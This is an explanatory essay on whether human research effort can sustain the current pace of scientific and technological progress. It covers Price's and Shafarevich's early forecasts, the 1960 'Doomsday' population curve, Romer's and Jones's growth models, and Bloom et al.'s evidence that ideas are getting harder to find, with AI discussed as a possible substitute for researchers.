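# How long science can keep its current pace without AI

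## The claim and what it assumes

In recent decades technologies have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, and so has the productivity of the economies that use them, while the number of researchers has multiplied. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports an estimate that the world's effective number of researchers grew by a factor of about 20 between 1930 and 2020, while technological progress kept roughly the same pace. The number of researchers therefore grew by a little over 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 21 years.

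Since the 1960s, a number of scientists and economists have concluded from these two trends that scientific progress will eventually slow unless something other than people takes over part of the work. They reason that steady progress requires an ever larger research workforce, and the supply of people is limited. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual candidate to take over some of the work. One estimate is that science will reach this point around the 2070s.

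Research effort, the total input to research, would have to keep growing. Economists measure it either as the number of researchers or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage. They divide by the wage because a government that doubles its science budget only to double its scientists' salaries has not increased research effort.

### Three premises

The argument assumes that the rate of progress is steady now, that steady progress needs growing research effort, and that research effort cannot grow for much longer. A reader can accept any two of these assumptions and reject the third, and what follows depends on which one they reject.

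The claim assumes that the pace of science has been steady. If it has been falling for years, research effort is already growing too slowly, and the problem began long before the 2070s. Cowen and Southwood (2019) reviewed the available measures in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* and found mixed evidence. Many per-person figures suggest a slowdown, while totals such as world output mostly look healthy.

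The link between progress and effort carries most of the weight. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple product:

yearly growth = research effort × research productivity

Research productivity is the percentage improvement that one unit of research effort yields in a year. If a firm's 1,000 researchers improve a product by 2 per cent a year and their research productivity then halves, the firm needs 2,000 researchers to maintain that rate. Bloom and his co-authors find that research productivity is falling sharply in a wide range of industries, products and firms. Economists build such findings into an idea production function, an equation that calculates the growth of technology from research effort and the current level of technology. The theory that lasting growth in technology requires lasting growth in research effort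 is called semi-endogenous growth.

The number of researchers has grown while the rate of progress has stayed steady, but that does not prove the growth was necessary. In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a conference on the work of Bloom and his co-authors. Some participants suggested that only the best researchers make real progress, that they are already in the field, and that everyone hired since has added very little. If so, limiting the number of researchers would barely slow progress. Alexander doubts this because a larger population should also contain more geniuses. He thinks the easy discoveries were made first. One man working with urine discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century, whereas discovering element 117 took facilities in the United States and Russia and a worldwide team of theorists. His explanation seems better, though one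 pair of elements is not enough to settle the question, and both explanations could be partly true.

A ceiling on human research effort follows almost arithmetically from its two inputs, population and the researcher share, which is the fraction of the workforce employed in research. The share cannot pass 100 per cent and in practice must stop far below that. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, interviewed by Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, expects world population to peak in about 30 years if present trends continue. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner instinctively distrusts the current alarm about birth rates because he has seen earlier panics fade, but he admits that he cannot find a logical reason why the pessimists are wrong. A rising researcher share can make up for a flat population for some decades. The real disagreement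 about this premise is over how many decades, which arithmetic cannot settle.

### What counts as progress

Whether science is speeding up, holding steady or slowing down depends to an embarrassing degree on what one counts.

The number of scientific articles published each year has doubled about every 10 to 15 years since 1900, according to *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024). This growth suggests a boom, and papers are the easiest scientific output to count. But a paper is a record of work done, and two papers can differ enormously in what they add.

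Discoveries are closer to what most people mean by scientific progress, but they are much harder to count, since somebody has to decide what qualifies and how much each one is worth. Physics World describes a study in which researchers built an index of knowledge and found that it grows by about the same amount each year, with occasional changes in the rate around major breakthroughs. By their measure, the same gain in knowledge takes more and more papers.

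Technological improvement is a change in some measure of how well something works, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a soybean field. Engineers and economists usually express it as a percentage per year.

Economic productivity is a broader measure still. The usual proxy for technology across a whole economy is total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract what they can attribute to extra inputs, and treat the remainder as growth in total factor productivity. In Cowen and Southwood's illustration, output rises by ten, land, labour and capital account for three each, and the remaining one comes from better methods. Productivity measures are appealing because they weight ideas by their practical use. Cowen and Southwood contrast Leonardo da Vinci's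 flying machine, which he drew in 1485 and which had no practical consequence, with the heavy mouldboard plough, a duller invention that fed a great many people in northern Europe.

In the argument about running out of researchers, the current rate of progress means the yearly percentage improvement in technologies and in total factor productivity, not the number of papers or discoveries. Productivity statistics can misclassify the sources of growth. A new painkiller that lets more people go to work is counted as extra labour rather than scientific progress, while a better-run office can be counted as technology. Gains can also appear long after the research behind them. Cowen and Southwood point out that the output gains of 2018 may come from things people learned in 2004 or even 1983. Laboratories could therefore be in serious trouble for a decade or two before it showed in the productivity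 figures.

An invented example shows the difference between a constant percentage rate and a constant number of discoveries. A technology starts with a performance of 100, and a team makes ten discoveries a year, each adding one point. Performance then rises by ten points every year, whereas if it improved by 10 per cent a year, the yearly gain would keep growing.

| Year | Performance with ten discoveries a year | Percentage gain over the next year | Performance at a steady 10 per cent | Discoveries needed over the next year |
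|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 259 | 26 |
| 20 | 300 | 3.3% | 673 | 67 |
| 40 | 500 | 2% | 4,526 | 453 |

The team making ten discoveries a year keeps up that pace for forty years, but the annual percentage growth in its total falls to a fifth of what it was. To keep the total growing by 10 per cent a year, the team would have to be making discoveries 45 times as fast by the end.

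This example assumes that each discovery adds a fixed number of points. Michael Webb, one of the economists behind the research-productivity findings, thinks that assumption is often wrong. *Is Science Slowing Down?* reports a conversation in which he gives the example of a new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller along one dimension. The material lets 5 per cent more transistors fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. If discoveries work like that, ten a year produce the same percentage growth every year, and a field that needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate must be needing more researchers for each discovery.

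The OECD treats this choice of yardstick as central to the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find. The question is whether a fixed group of researchers should be expected to deliver constant percentage gains or only constant absolute ones. The dispute matters less for how long the current rate can last, because holding the percentage takes more and more researchers either way. The two camps disagree about whether to call that a decline. The yardstick does affect how concerned to be, since someone who cares about absolute gains could see nothing wrong with the team in the table.

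### What a soft upper bound is

A date like the 2070s is a rough estimate of the latest date until which human research effort alone can sustain the current pace of progress. Progress could slow well before then if governments cut research budgets or populations shrink sooner than projected. People can also make the date later by training more researchers or having more children.

Past forecasts give good reason to treat such dates as approximate. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, May 2026) collects predictions that called the end of a trend too early. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same of solar installation. Alexander grants that all exponential growth ends, but says it often ends long after experts expect. He advises forecasters to understand the process behind a trend if possible,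 and to rely on the trend's age only when they know nothing else. The process that supplies researchers is relatively well understood. People who will be 45 in the 2070s are being born about now, so the supply of mid-career scientists in that decade is easier to bound than future solar installation.

The bound gives no information about when AI will be able to do research. Science may need AI by a certain date to keep its pace and still not have it. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, the economist Robin Hanson derives a comparable limit from falling population. He estimates that, before innovation pauses, the world will produce roughly as much more of it as a familiar, growing world would in 60 to 90 years. He thinks reaching human-level AI before that pause would be "quite a challenge", and in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he puts it among the "off chances".

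Actual forecasts of AI rest on other evidence. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gave a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75 per cent chance by 2045. He based this on how fast AI systems have been improving, not on the supply of human scientists. The limit on human effort will probably never constrain science if he is right, but it will matter a great deal if he is badly wrong.

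One argument that science will get the inputs it needs rests on its track record, and it is stronger than it may first seem. In 1970 a sensible person could have dismissed the idea of a million transistors on a chip, but the trend continued until chips had that many. Perhaps science will also find whatever it needs to continue its steady progress. Alexander makes roughly this case in *Is Science Slowing Down?*. Five months later, in *1960* (2019), he described a trend that did break. The world economy had been doubling faster and faster for most of recorded history, but around 1960 it stopped speeding up. His explanation, which he marks as very speculative, is that population growth had been driving the acceleration and population left its old path at about that time. A trend thousands of years old apparently ended when the supply of people no longer grew fast enough to sustain it. Science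 faces a similar situation, which suggests giving only modest weight to its past trend.

### Four possible outcomes

In the least dramatic outcome, AI supplies the growth in research effort that people no longer can, and technologies keep improving at about the pace of recent decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse use about 4 per cent a year as the default growth of the research workforce, so AI would only have to add the equivalent of a few per cent to the world's research effort each year. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this could happen once artificial researchers are as capable as human ones, because more computing power would then mean more research.

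If nothing fills the gap, science stalls, meaning that its rate of progress falls towards zero and does not recover. Discoveries can continue during a stall, as they do for the team in the table, which makes ten a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the underlying result, which is that a fixed population of researchers cannot generate exponential growth in a semi-endogenous model. Hanson's version is more pessimistic because he expects the population to shrink.

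Science could also accelerate without a singularity, rising to a faster rate that then levels off or fades. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, sustaining progress at ten times the default pace would require research effort to grow by about 40 per cent a year, on top of a large initial jump. Acceleration can also run into a limit, for instance if some part of research has to happen one step at a time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates that if this is true of a tenth of scientific work, no number of AI systems can speed up science as a whole more than about tenfold.

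A singularity is growth that keeps speeding up through its own feedback until it far exceeds any historical rate. *1960* illustrates the mathematics with a population that takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, with each interval half the last. The intervals add up to 2,000 years, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, which no real population would do. With AI, the feedback would come from research. AI systems would do the work of researchers and produce better AI systems, which would do still more research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop and identifies diminishing returns as a force against it. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on whether each round of progress adds more research capacity than the next round requires. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that if it adds less,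 the acceleration fades and growth slows down again.

Philosophers often use the word "singularity" more narrowly. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI systems will soon become many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. Thorstad argues that its defenders have not supported the growth assumptions behind it. Someone could agree with him entirely and still expect AI to maintain the current rate of progress, or to raise it severalfold.

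The outcomes can also follow one another. Human research effort might stop growing in the 2060s, and progress might slow for a generation before capable AI appears. Or AI might bring a few decades of very fast science that use up the easier discoveries, after which progress stalls.

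## 1960 to 1980: early predictions that science would run out of people and money

The first warnings of a limit on science came before economists had measured how much research steady progress takes. They were based on the fact that science had been doubling in size for about three centuries, much faster than the population and the economy that supplied its people and money, and could not outgrow them forever.

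Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made the best-known version of this argument in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Whether he counted scientists, journals or papers, the total doubled every 10 to 15 years and grew roughly 100,000-fold over three centuries. His most quoted line is that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. This follows from the doubling time. If the total doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, science doubles three times within one career, and seven in eight of all scientists so far belong to the current generation. The same was true in 1700 and 1800, so the line is not evidence that 1963 was unusual.

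In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) also offered a reason for the doubling. An average paper attracts about one new citation a year, and a new paper cites about 12 older ones, so every 12 existing papers give rise to one more each year. At that rate, the literature would grow by about 8 per cent a year and double about every nine years, slightly faster than his own counts showed. Price expected the trouble to come in finding people to write all these papers, which this explanation does not cover.

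### How many doublings were left

When The New York Review of Books reviewed the book in June 1963, trained scientific workers made up about 2 per cent of the American labour force, and spending on research and development was about 2 per cent of the gross national product.

Suppose the labour force stays the same size and the number of scientists doubles every 15 years. Scientists then make up 4 per cent of the labour force in 1978, 8 per cent in 1993, 16 per cent in 2008 and 32 per cent in 2023, and their share passes 100 per cent in about 2048. If their number doubles every 10 years, the share passes 100 per cent in 2019. If the labour force also grows, doubling every 50 years, the two dates move only to 2084 and 2034.

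Price also argued that science had grown by five orders of magnitude and could not grow by another two, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Pendlebury, *Science's Go-Go Growth*). Growing by two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years if science doubles every 10 to 15 years.

Not everyone could be a scientist. If the ceiling is 10 per cent of the labour force, the number of scientists reaches it between 1986 and 1998. A tenfold change in the ceiling moves the date by only 33 to 50 years, so people could predict a limit with some confidence without knowing where it was.

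Price thought that money would run out before people did. According to the review, he calculated that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of that total. To get three times as many good scientists, a country needs nine times as many scientists and 81 times the money. A country that spent 2 per cent of its national product on research would then need about 160 per cent, which is impossible. The review gives his result as more than double the national product, which follows if the starting share was nearer 2.5 per cent.

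### The logistic curve and its date

Since exponential growth had to end, Price proposed that science was following a logistic curve. Such a curve looks exponential at first and then levels off, because its growth rate shrinks along with the room that remains:

yearly growth rate = early growth rate × (1 − size / ceiling)

Once science reached half its ceiling, it would be growing at half its original percentage rate. Price noted that the transition from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, however high the ceiling is. Under this formula, science would grow from about a quarter of its ceiling to about three quarters in that time.

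He believed he could already see the transition starting. In the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, scientific manpower and literature had been falling further below the old trend since about 1950, though recovery from the war had hidden this at first. Three doubling periods take 30 to 45 years, so counting from 1950, he expected a "virtual breakdown" of the old pattern of growth between 1980 and 1995.

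Two of his qualifications matter for judging him. He expected developing countries to keep the world total doubling at its usual rate even while the leading countries saturated. He also allowed for outcomes other than a quiet leveling off. According to the review, a curve near its ceiling can start swinging wildly up and down, as the output of some minerals has done, or conditions can change and a new curve can start from the old ceiling, as happened with the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages.

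### Shafarevich on money

The Russian mathematician and dissident Igor Shafarevich used science's doubling times to forecast its cost in "Does Russia Have a Future?", an essay in *From Under the Rubble*, a collection that circulated underground in the Soviet Union and was published in Paris in 1974. In a passage quoted by Remizov (2025) in *Remembering Igor R. Shafarevich*, he wrote that scientific output was doubling every 10 to 15 years, that the number of scientists was growing at a similar rate, and that spending was rising almost as fast. He concluded that science would cost more than society's whole gross product by the end of the century. He expected insurmountable difficulties well before that, probably in the 1980s.

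The date does not follow from his own figures. At the fastest rate he mentions, spending would double 2.6 times between 1974 and 2000, a sixfold increase. Even if the economy never grew, science would have had to take about a sixth of the gross product in 1974 to cost all of it by 2000. Starting from the American share of 2 per cent, spending would have to double about every four and a half years. Price's rule about the square of the number of scientists comes close, with a doubling every 5 to 7.5 years, but the passage does not use it.

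Shafarevich complained mainly about the size of science, not its cost. He thought that size had turned research into a race in which most scientists see only the heels of the person in front. He hoped science could return to the way Archimedes, Galileo and Mendel worked, without millions of people or billions in funding. That amounts to hoping for an enormous rise in research productivity, and he did not explain how it would happen.

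### The population curve that reached infinity

Price and Shafarevich both took the supply of people as given and asked how long science could keep taking a larger share of it. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, at the University of Illinois, had already modelled the supply itself in *Doomsday* (1960), and in their model population growth sped up instead of levelling off. They began with the standard logistic assumption that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. They suspected that humans are different because people communicate and can form coalitions against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster in percentage terms.

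They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator goes to zero and the population goes to infinity. That value corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, though the fit had a margin of 5.5 years either way.

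This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling was due in about 33 years and the one after that about 17 years later. Von Foerster and colleagues were proud of how stable the date was. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

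As of early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the world has about 8.3 billion people, while the equation gives more than a trillion.

The equation's prediction failed gradually. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, world population was still above the equation's curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the curve requires the growth rate to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen back to about 1.5 per cent by 1994. Population therefore stayed close to the curve for three decades after the growth rate had stopped rising. The equation gives 27 billion people for the start of 2020, more than three times the real number.

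### Why the loop broke

Scott Alexander's "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019) attributes von Foerster's curve to technology. The 1960 paper itself puts communication first and brings in technology only near the end, where it concludes that people have always managed to invent what they needed to feed themselves. Still, Alexander's version is more useful here because it includes research.

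Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so that technology grows in proportion to population. Suppose also that people have as many children as they can feed, so that population grows exactly as fast as technology. Then:

growth rate of technology = c × N

growth rate of population = growth rate of technology

so dN/dt = c × N², and N = 1 / (c × (t₀ − t))

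Here c is a constant and t₀ is the date at which the equation's value becomes infinite. The equation is nearly the same as the 1960 one, but with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

The second assumption failed. People can only have children so fast, however rich they get, and at some point technology began to improve faster than population could grow. Alexander credits the researcher Paul Christiano with most of these ideas, including the suggestion that this happened in England from about 1650. Output stayed on its old path, but more and more of it went into higher incomes instead of more people. Then, in the twentieth century, couples began to have fewer children than they could afford. Machines replaced some of the missing labour, but as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". More money used to produce more inventors by feeding more people, but now it mostly pays for more people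 to go to college. This has a much weaker effect on the number of inventors, because it only raises the educated share of a population that no longer grows with wealth.

He suggests that AI could restore the old link, because money can buy more AI systems and those systems could do research. They would not need to be much smarter than people. As long as more wealth buys more computing power for research, growth could become hyperbolic again, at least until it meets another bottleneck.

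The evidence for a clean break in 1960 is weaker than the story suggests. Alexander plots how long the world economy took to double against the number of years before 2020, on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. Counting back from 2100 instead bunches the last few points together and makes the break look much less dramatic. Christiano's own version avoids this problem by plotting growth against the size of the economy, and it shows a similar pattern. Neither graph can establish that population was the cause. The demographic half of the argument is better supported, since the growth rate of the world's population did stop rising in the 1960s.

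### What happened to papers and researchers

Price's critics usually judge him by the growth of the scientific literature, and by that measure he did badly. In *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) call his "scientific doomsday" a strikingly false prediction, given that mainstream journals in science, technology and medicine now publish about 3.5 million papers a year. The literature was entering a phase of faster growth in the years when Price thought he saw saturation beginning. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four publication databases and found that the number of publications grew by 5.08 per cent a year from 1952 to 2018, doubling every 14 years, compared with 3.78 per cent a year over the previous seven decades.

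They also tested his curve directly. A single exponential fits better than a single logistic curve for publications as a whole and for the life sciences. In the physical and technical sciences the logistic curve fits slightly better, although a chain of exponentials with different rates fits much better than either. The test uses cumulative totals, so a recent slowdown would take years to show, but more recent counts give no sign of one. *The strain on scientific publishing* (2023) reports that Scopus and Web of Science, two established indexes of the literature, held about 47 per cent more articles for 2022 than for 2016, or 6.6 per cent growth a year.

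"Strikingly false" is too harsh. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price* gives the full sentence about doomsday, in which Price places it "less than a century distant", so some time before 2063. He was also describing what would happen if growth did not slow. The dates he gave for a breakdown, between 1980 and 1995, have passed, but he made that forecast about the leading scientific countries and expected the world total to keep doubling.

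Price's main mistake was to treat journals, papers and scientists as interchangeable measures, when they have since grown at different rates. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, extended Price's line for journals to 2000 and got one million, when the actual number was about 40,000. The number of papers kept growing at nearly the old rate, but the number of researchers grew much more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply that the number of researchers doubled every 21 years, which amounts to about a sevenfold rise from 1963 to 2020. Price's doubling times would have given a rise of between 14 and 52 times. *The strain on scientific publishing* describes recent growth in the number of practising scientists as limited, if there has been any at all. The literature can keep growing for a while even so, because each scientist can put their name to more papers.

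Price was right that growth in the number of scientists would fall below the old trend and that a ceiling exists, but wrong about how soon the ceiling would limit growth. Shafarevich was also wrong only about the date, since research spending cannot exceed the whole national product. He did not allow for research budgets growing more slowly, which is roughly what happened, and the leading scientific countries still spend only a few per cent of national product on research. Von Foerster and his co-authors made a different kind of error. Their population curve had no ceiling, but growth turned out to be limited by how many children people want. They wrote the paper as a warning and proposed holding families to a little over two children. The world average is now close to that, without the control mechanism they thought would be needed.

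Baker and colleagues credit the spread of universities, which pay for much of their research out of teaching, with delaying the predicted limit to science's growth. In 1950, 1.3 per cent of the world's young people were in higher education, and scientists in 36 countries published papers. By 2020, about 40 per cent were in higher education, and scientists in 220 countries and territories published papers. They take this as a reason to expect continued growth, but most of this expansion cannot happen again. The enrolment rate doubled nearly five times in those 70 years, and it can double only 1.3 more times before it reaches 100 per cent. There are hardly any countries left to add. The number of universities and colleges that publish research rose 28-fold between 1950 and 1980, fivefold between 1980 and 2010, and by about 7 per cent in the following decade.

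## 1990 to 2020: economists measure how much research steady progress takes

Price could count scientists and papers, but he had no measure of how much progress the extra scientists produced. Economists developed one between 1990 and 2020, starting from a model in which a fixed number of researchers can improve technology at a steady rate forever. By 2020, the best-known estimate was that the United States must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

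### Romer's model

The economist Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, attributed growth to the deliberate work of people who hope to profit from it. He started from the premise that any number of people can use a design at the same time. A company that doubles its output of hard disks needs a second factory and twice as many workers, but it does not need to design the disk again. Other inventors can also study the design and use what they learn in their own work, even if a patent stops them from copying it.

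This gave him an equation for research:

new designs per year = δ × H × A

A is the number of designs that already exist, H is the human capital employed in research (roughly, the number of researchers weighted by their education), and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × H

In Romer's model, the growth rate depends on the number of researchers, not on the level of technology. If 100,000 researchers produce growth of 2 per cent a year, the same 100,000 will produce 2 per cent a year for ever, and hiring another 100,000 will raise growth permanently to 4 per cent. Romer remarked that human capital must eventually approach an upper bound, but in his model growth would not slow when the number of researchers stopped rising.

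The result depends on how much old knowledge helps new research. Romer compares an engineer of his own day with an equally educated one a century earlier, and says the later engineer gets more done because she can draw on everything people have learned since. That is plausible, but his equation relies on the stronger assumption that each researcher's output of designs rises in exact proportion to the number of existing designs. He acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If knowledge helped less than proportionally, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He chose proportionality partly because it made the algebra easier, and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

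### Jones and the idea production function

Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, presented such evidence in 1995. If Romer's equation is right, growth should rise and fall with the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* restates Jones's point with longer data. American growth in income per person since 1870, and in total factor productivity since the 1930s, has been fairly stable or has declined. Research effort, meanwhile, rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. By Romer's equation, that increase would raise productivity growth of 1.5 per cent a year to about 35 per cent.

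Jones kept the idea that researchers produce technology, but dropped the assumption that research stays equally easy as technology advances. The idea production function in this tradition is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is now the level of technology, which for a whole economy usually means total factor productivity. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with research effort. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. When technology improves by 1 per cent, the same research effort yields about β per cent less growth than before. Romer's model is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

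The steady rate of progress follows in a few steps. Let S grow by n per cent a year and A by g per cent a year. Then S^λ grows by λn per cent a year, and A^(−β) shrinks by βg per cent a year. The growth rate of technology stays constant only if these two changes cancel out:

λn = βg, so g = λn/β

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4.5 per cent a year. Technology then improves by 4.5/3 = 1.5 per cent a year. Research effort doubles in a little over 15 years, and in that time technology improves by 26 per cent. Since 1.26 cubed is 2, each researcher then produces half as much growth as before, so twice as many researchers still improve technology by 1.5 per cent a year.

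An economy growing at a different rate moves towards this one. If technology were improving by 3 per cent a year, research productivity would fall by 9 per cent a year while effort rose by only 4.5 per cent, so growth would slow until it reached 1.5 per cent.

The steady rate of progress depends on how fast research effort grows, not on the amount of effort. Suppose a government doubles the number of researchers once, and the number then grows at its old rate. Technology's growth rate doubles at first, then slowly returns to 1.5 per cent, leaving technology about 26 per cent better than it would have been. In Romer's model, growth would stay doubled. If research effort stops growing, n is zero and so is the steady rate.

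### Looking inside the economy

Jones's evidence concerned the whole economy, and by the late 1990s several economists had found a way to reconcile it with constant research productivity. A growing economy makes more kinds of products. If the additional researchers spread out over the new products, the number working on each product may stay the same, and so may the rate at which each product improves. Romer's equation could then hold for each product while seeming to fail for the economy as a whole.

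To find out, Bloom and his co-authors had to study products one at a time, so they spent most of their paper on chips, crops and drugs. For each, they needed a measure of output and a measure of effort.

They generally measured output as the percentage improvement per year. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such men the money could have hired. This partly addresses the complaint that recent recruits are less talented than earlier ones, since a less talented researcher should earn less and so count for less. For the whole economy, they used total factor productivity as the output and investment in "intellectual property products" as the input. This investment is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films, so it is a rather loose measure of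 research effort.

Their 2017 working paper gives these results:

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 | 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 9 | 6.3 |
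| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 21 | 2.5 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 | 6.8 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 | – |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | 7 | – |
| All cancers, publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 116 | – |
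| Listed firms, sales | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 | 1.1 |

Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity for the whole economy comes from the rise in research effort. Slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when American productivity growth recovered, and then fell again.

**Chips.** Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. The economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. For conglomerates such as IBM, they used patents to estimate what share of the spending went on semiconductors. Other ways of dividing up the money put the fall in research productivity at between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone the fall is 347-fold, but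 that figure means very little because Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971. The main risk is that the early data miss firms that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise in research effort. The economists tried to avoid this by including companies such as Fairchild that are no longer household names.

**Crops.** Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table covers only research on seeds. When the economists add research on pesticides and other crop protection, corn's research productivity falls 12-fold instead of 52-fold, and cotton's rises by 1.3 per cent a year. The published version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) concludes that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", though cotton is a small exception on this broader measure.

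**Medicine.** Since 1950 US life expectancy has risen by a nearly steady 1.8 years or so per decade, not by a constant percentage. The economists therefore measured progress in years of life saved, and measured effort by counting published papers or clinical trials. In the mid-1980s each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 with just over one. The figure had been rising until the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder. Papers and trials are the weakest measures of effort in the study. Each scientist now puts their name to more papers, so counting papers overstates how much effort has grown, and for cancer as a whole the result depends almost entirely on whether one counts papers or trials. The figure for new drugs is more reliable because it uses research spending.

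**Firms.** To check whether these cases were typical, the economists studied listed American companies, treating growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. On average, research productivity fell by about 9 per cent a year. It stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5 per cent of firms and rose in 12 to 22 per cent, depending on the sample. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but including those firms, with a minimum growth rate of 1 per cent, still gives a fall of six to eight times over three decades. This does not address another problem with the measure, which is that a young company often grows quickly and then slows down as it fills its market, even if its research is as productive as before.

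### What β means for the whole economy

Research productivity is falling faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips have by far the lowest β in the table because β divides the fall in research productivity by the progress made over the same period. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while the technology improved by 35 per cent a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the economy, a fall of about 5 per cent a year accompanied improvement of only about 1.5 per cent, so β is more than 3. Chip research got harder quickly because so many people were doing it and the technology advanced so far. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, demand for computing grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

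The value of β for the economy depends on the wage used to convert spending into researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, tried two alternative wage measures. If the pay of equally able graduates has risen by 1 per cent a year more than the statistics show, β is 2.5. Using income per person instead of graduate pay gives 2.6. Without either adjustment, the same tables imply about 3.1, somewhat below the 2017 figure of 3.4.

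These differences matter less than they seem to. Assuming faster wage growth lowers β, but it also lowers the growth of research effort, from 4.3 to 3.3 per cent a year. The steady rate is then 3.3/2.5, or 1.3 per cent, and the original figures give 4.3/3.4, which is also 1.3 per cent. (Actual productivity growth averaged a little more because it was higher at the start of the period than at the end.)

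The economists set λ to 1 because nobody agrees on the right value. If it is 0.75 instead, the same data give a β of about 2.7, and the ratio λ/β falls only from 0.29 to 0.28. So the past century's data show fairly well how much growth in technology goes with a given growth in effort, though they give little information about λ and β separately.

American firms use ideas from everywhere, so American research effort may be the wrong input. The number of researchers in the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015. With China and Russia included, the number rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity declines at least as much with broader counts like these as with the American count.

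### Percentages or absolute gains

The main objection to these findings is that they compare a percentage with a number of people. Transistors per chip have grown exponentially, and so has the number of people working on them. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find in the "level-log specification", which compares the number of researchers with the percentage growth of technology, but asks why that should be the benchmark. The critics would rather compare numbers with numbers, or percentages with percentages. In defence of the original comparison, Michael Webb gives the example of a new material that shrinks a transistor by the same percentage however many the chip already holds.

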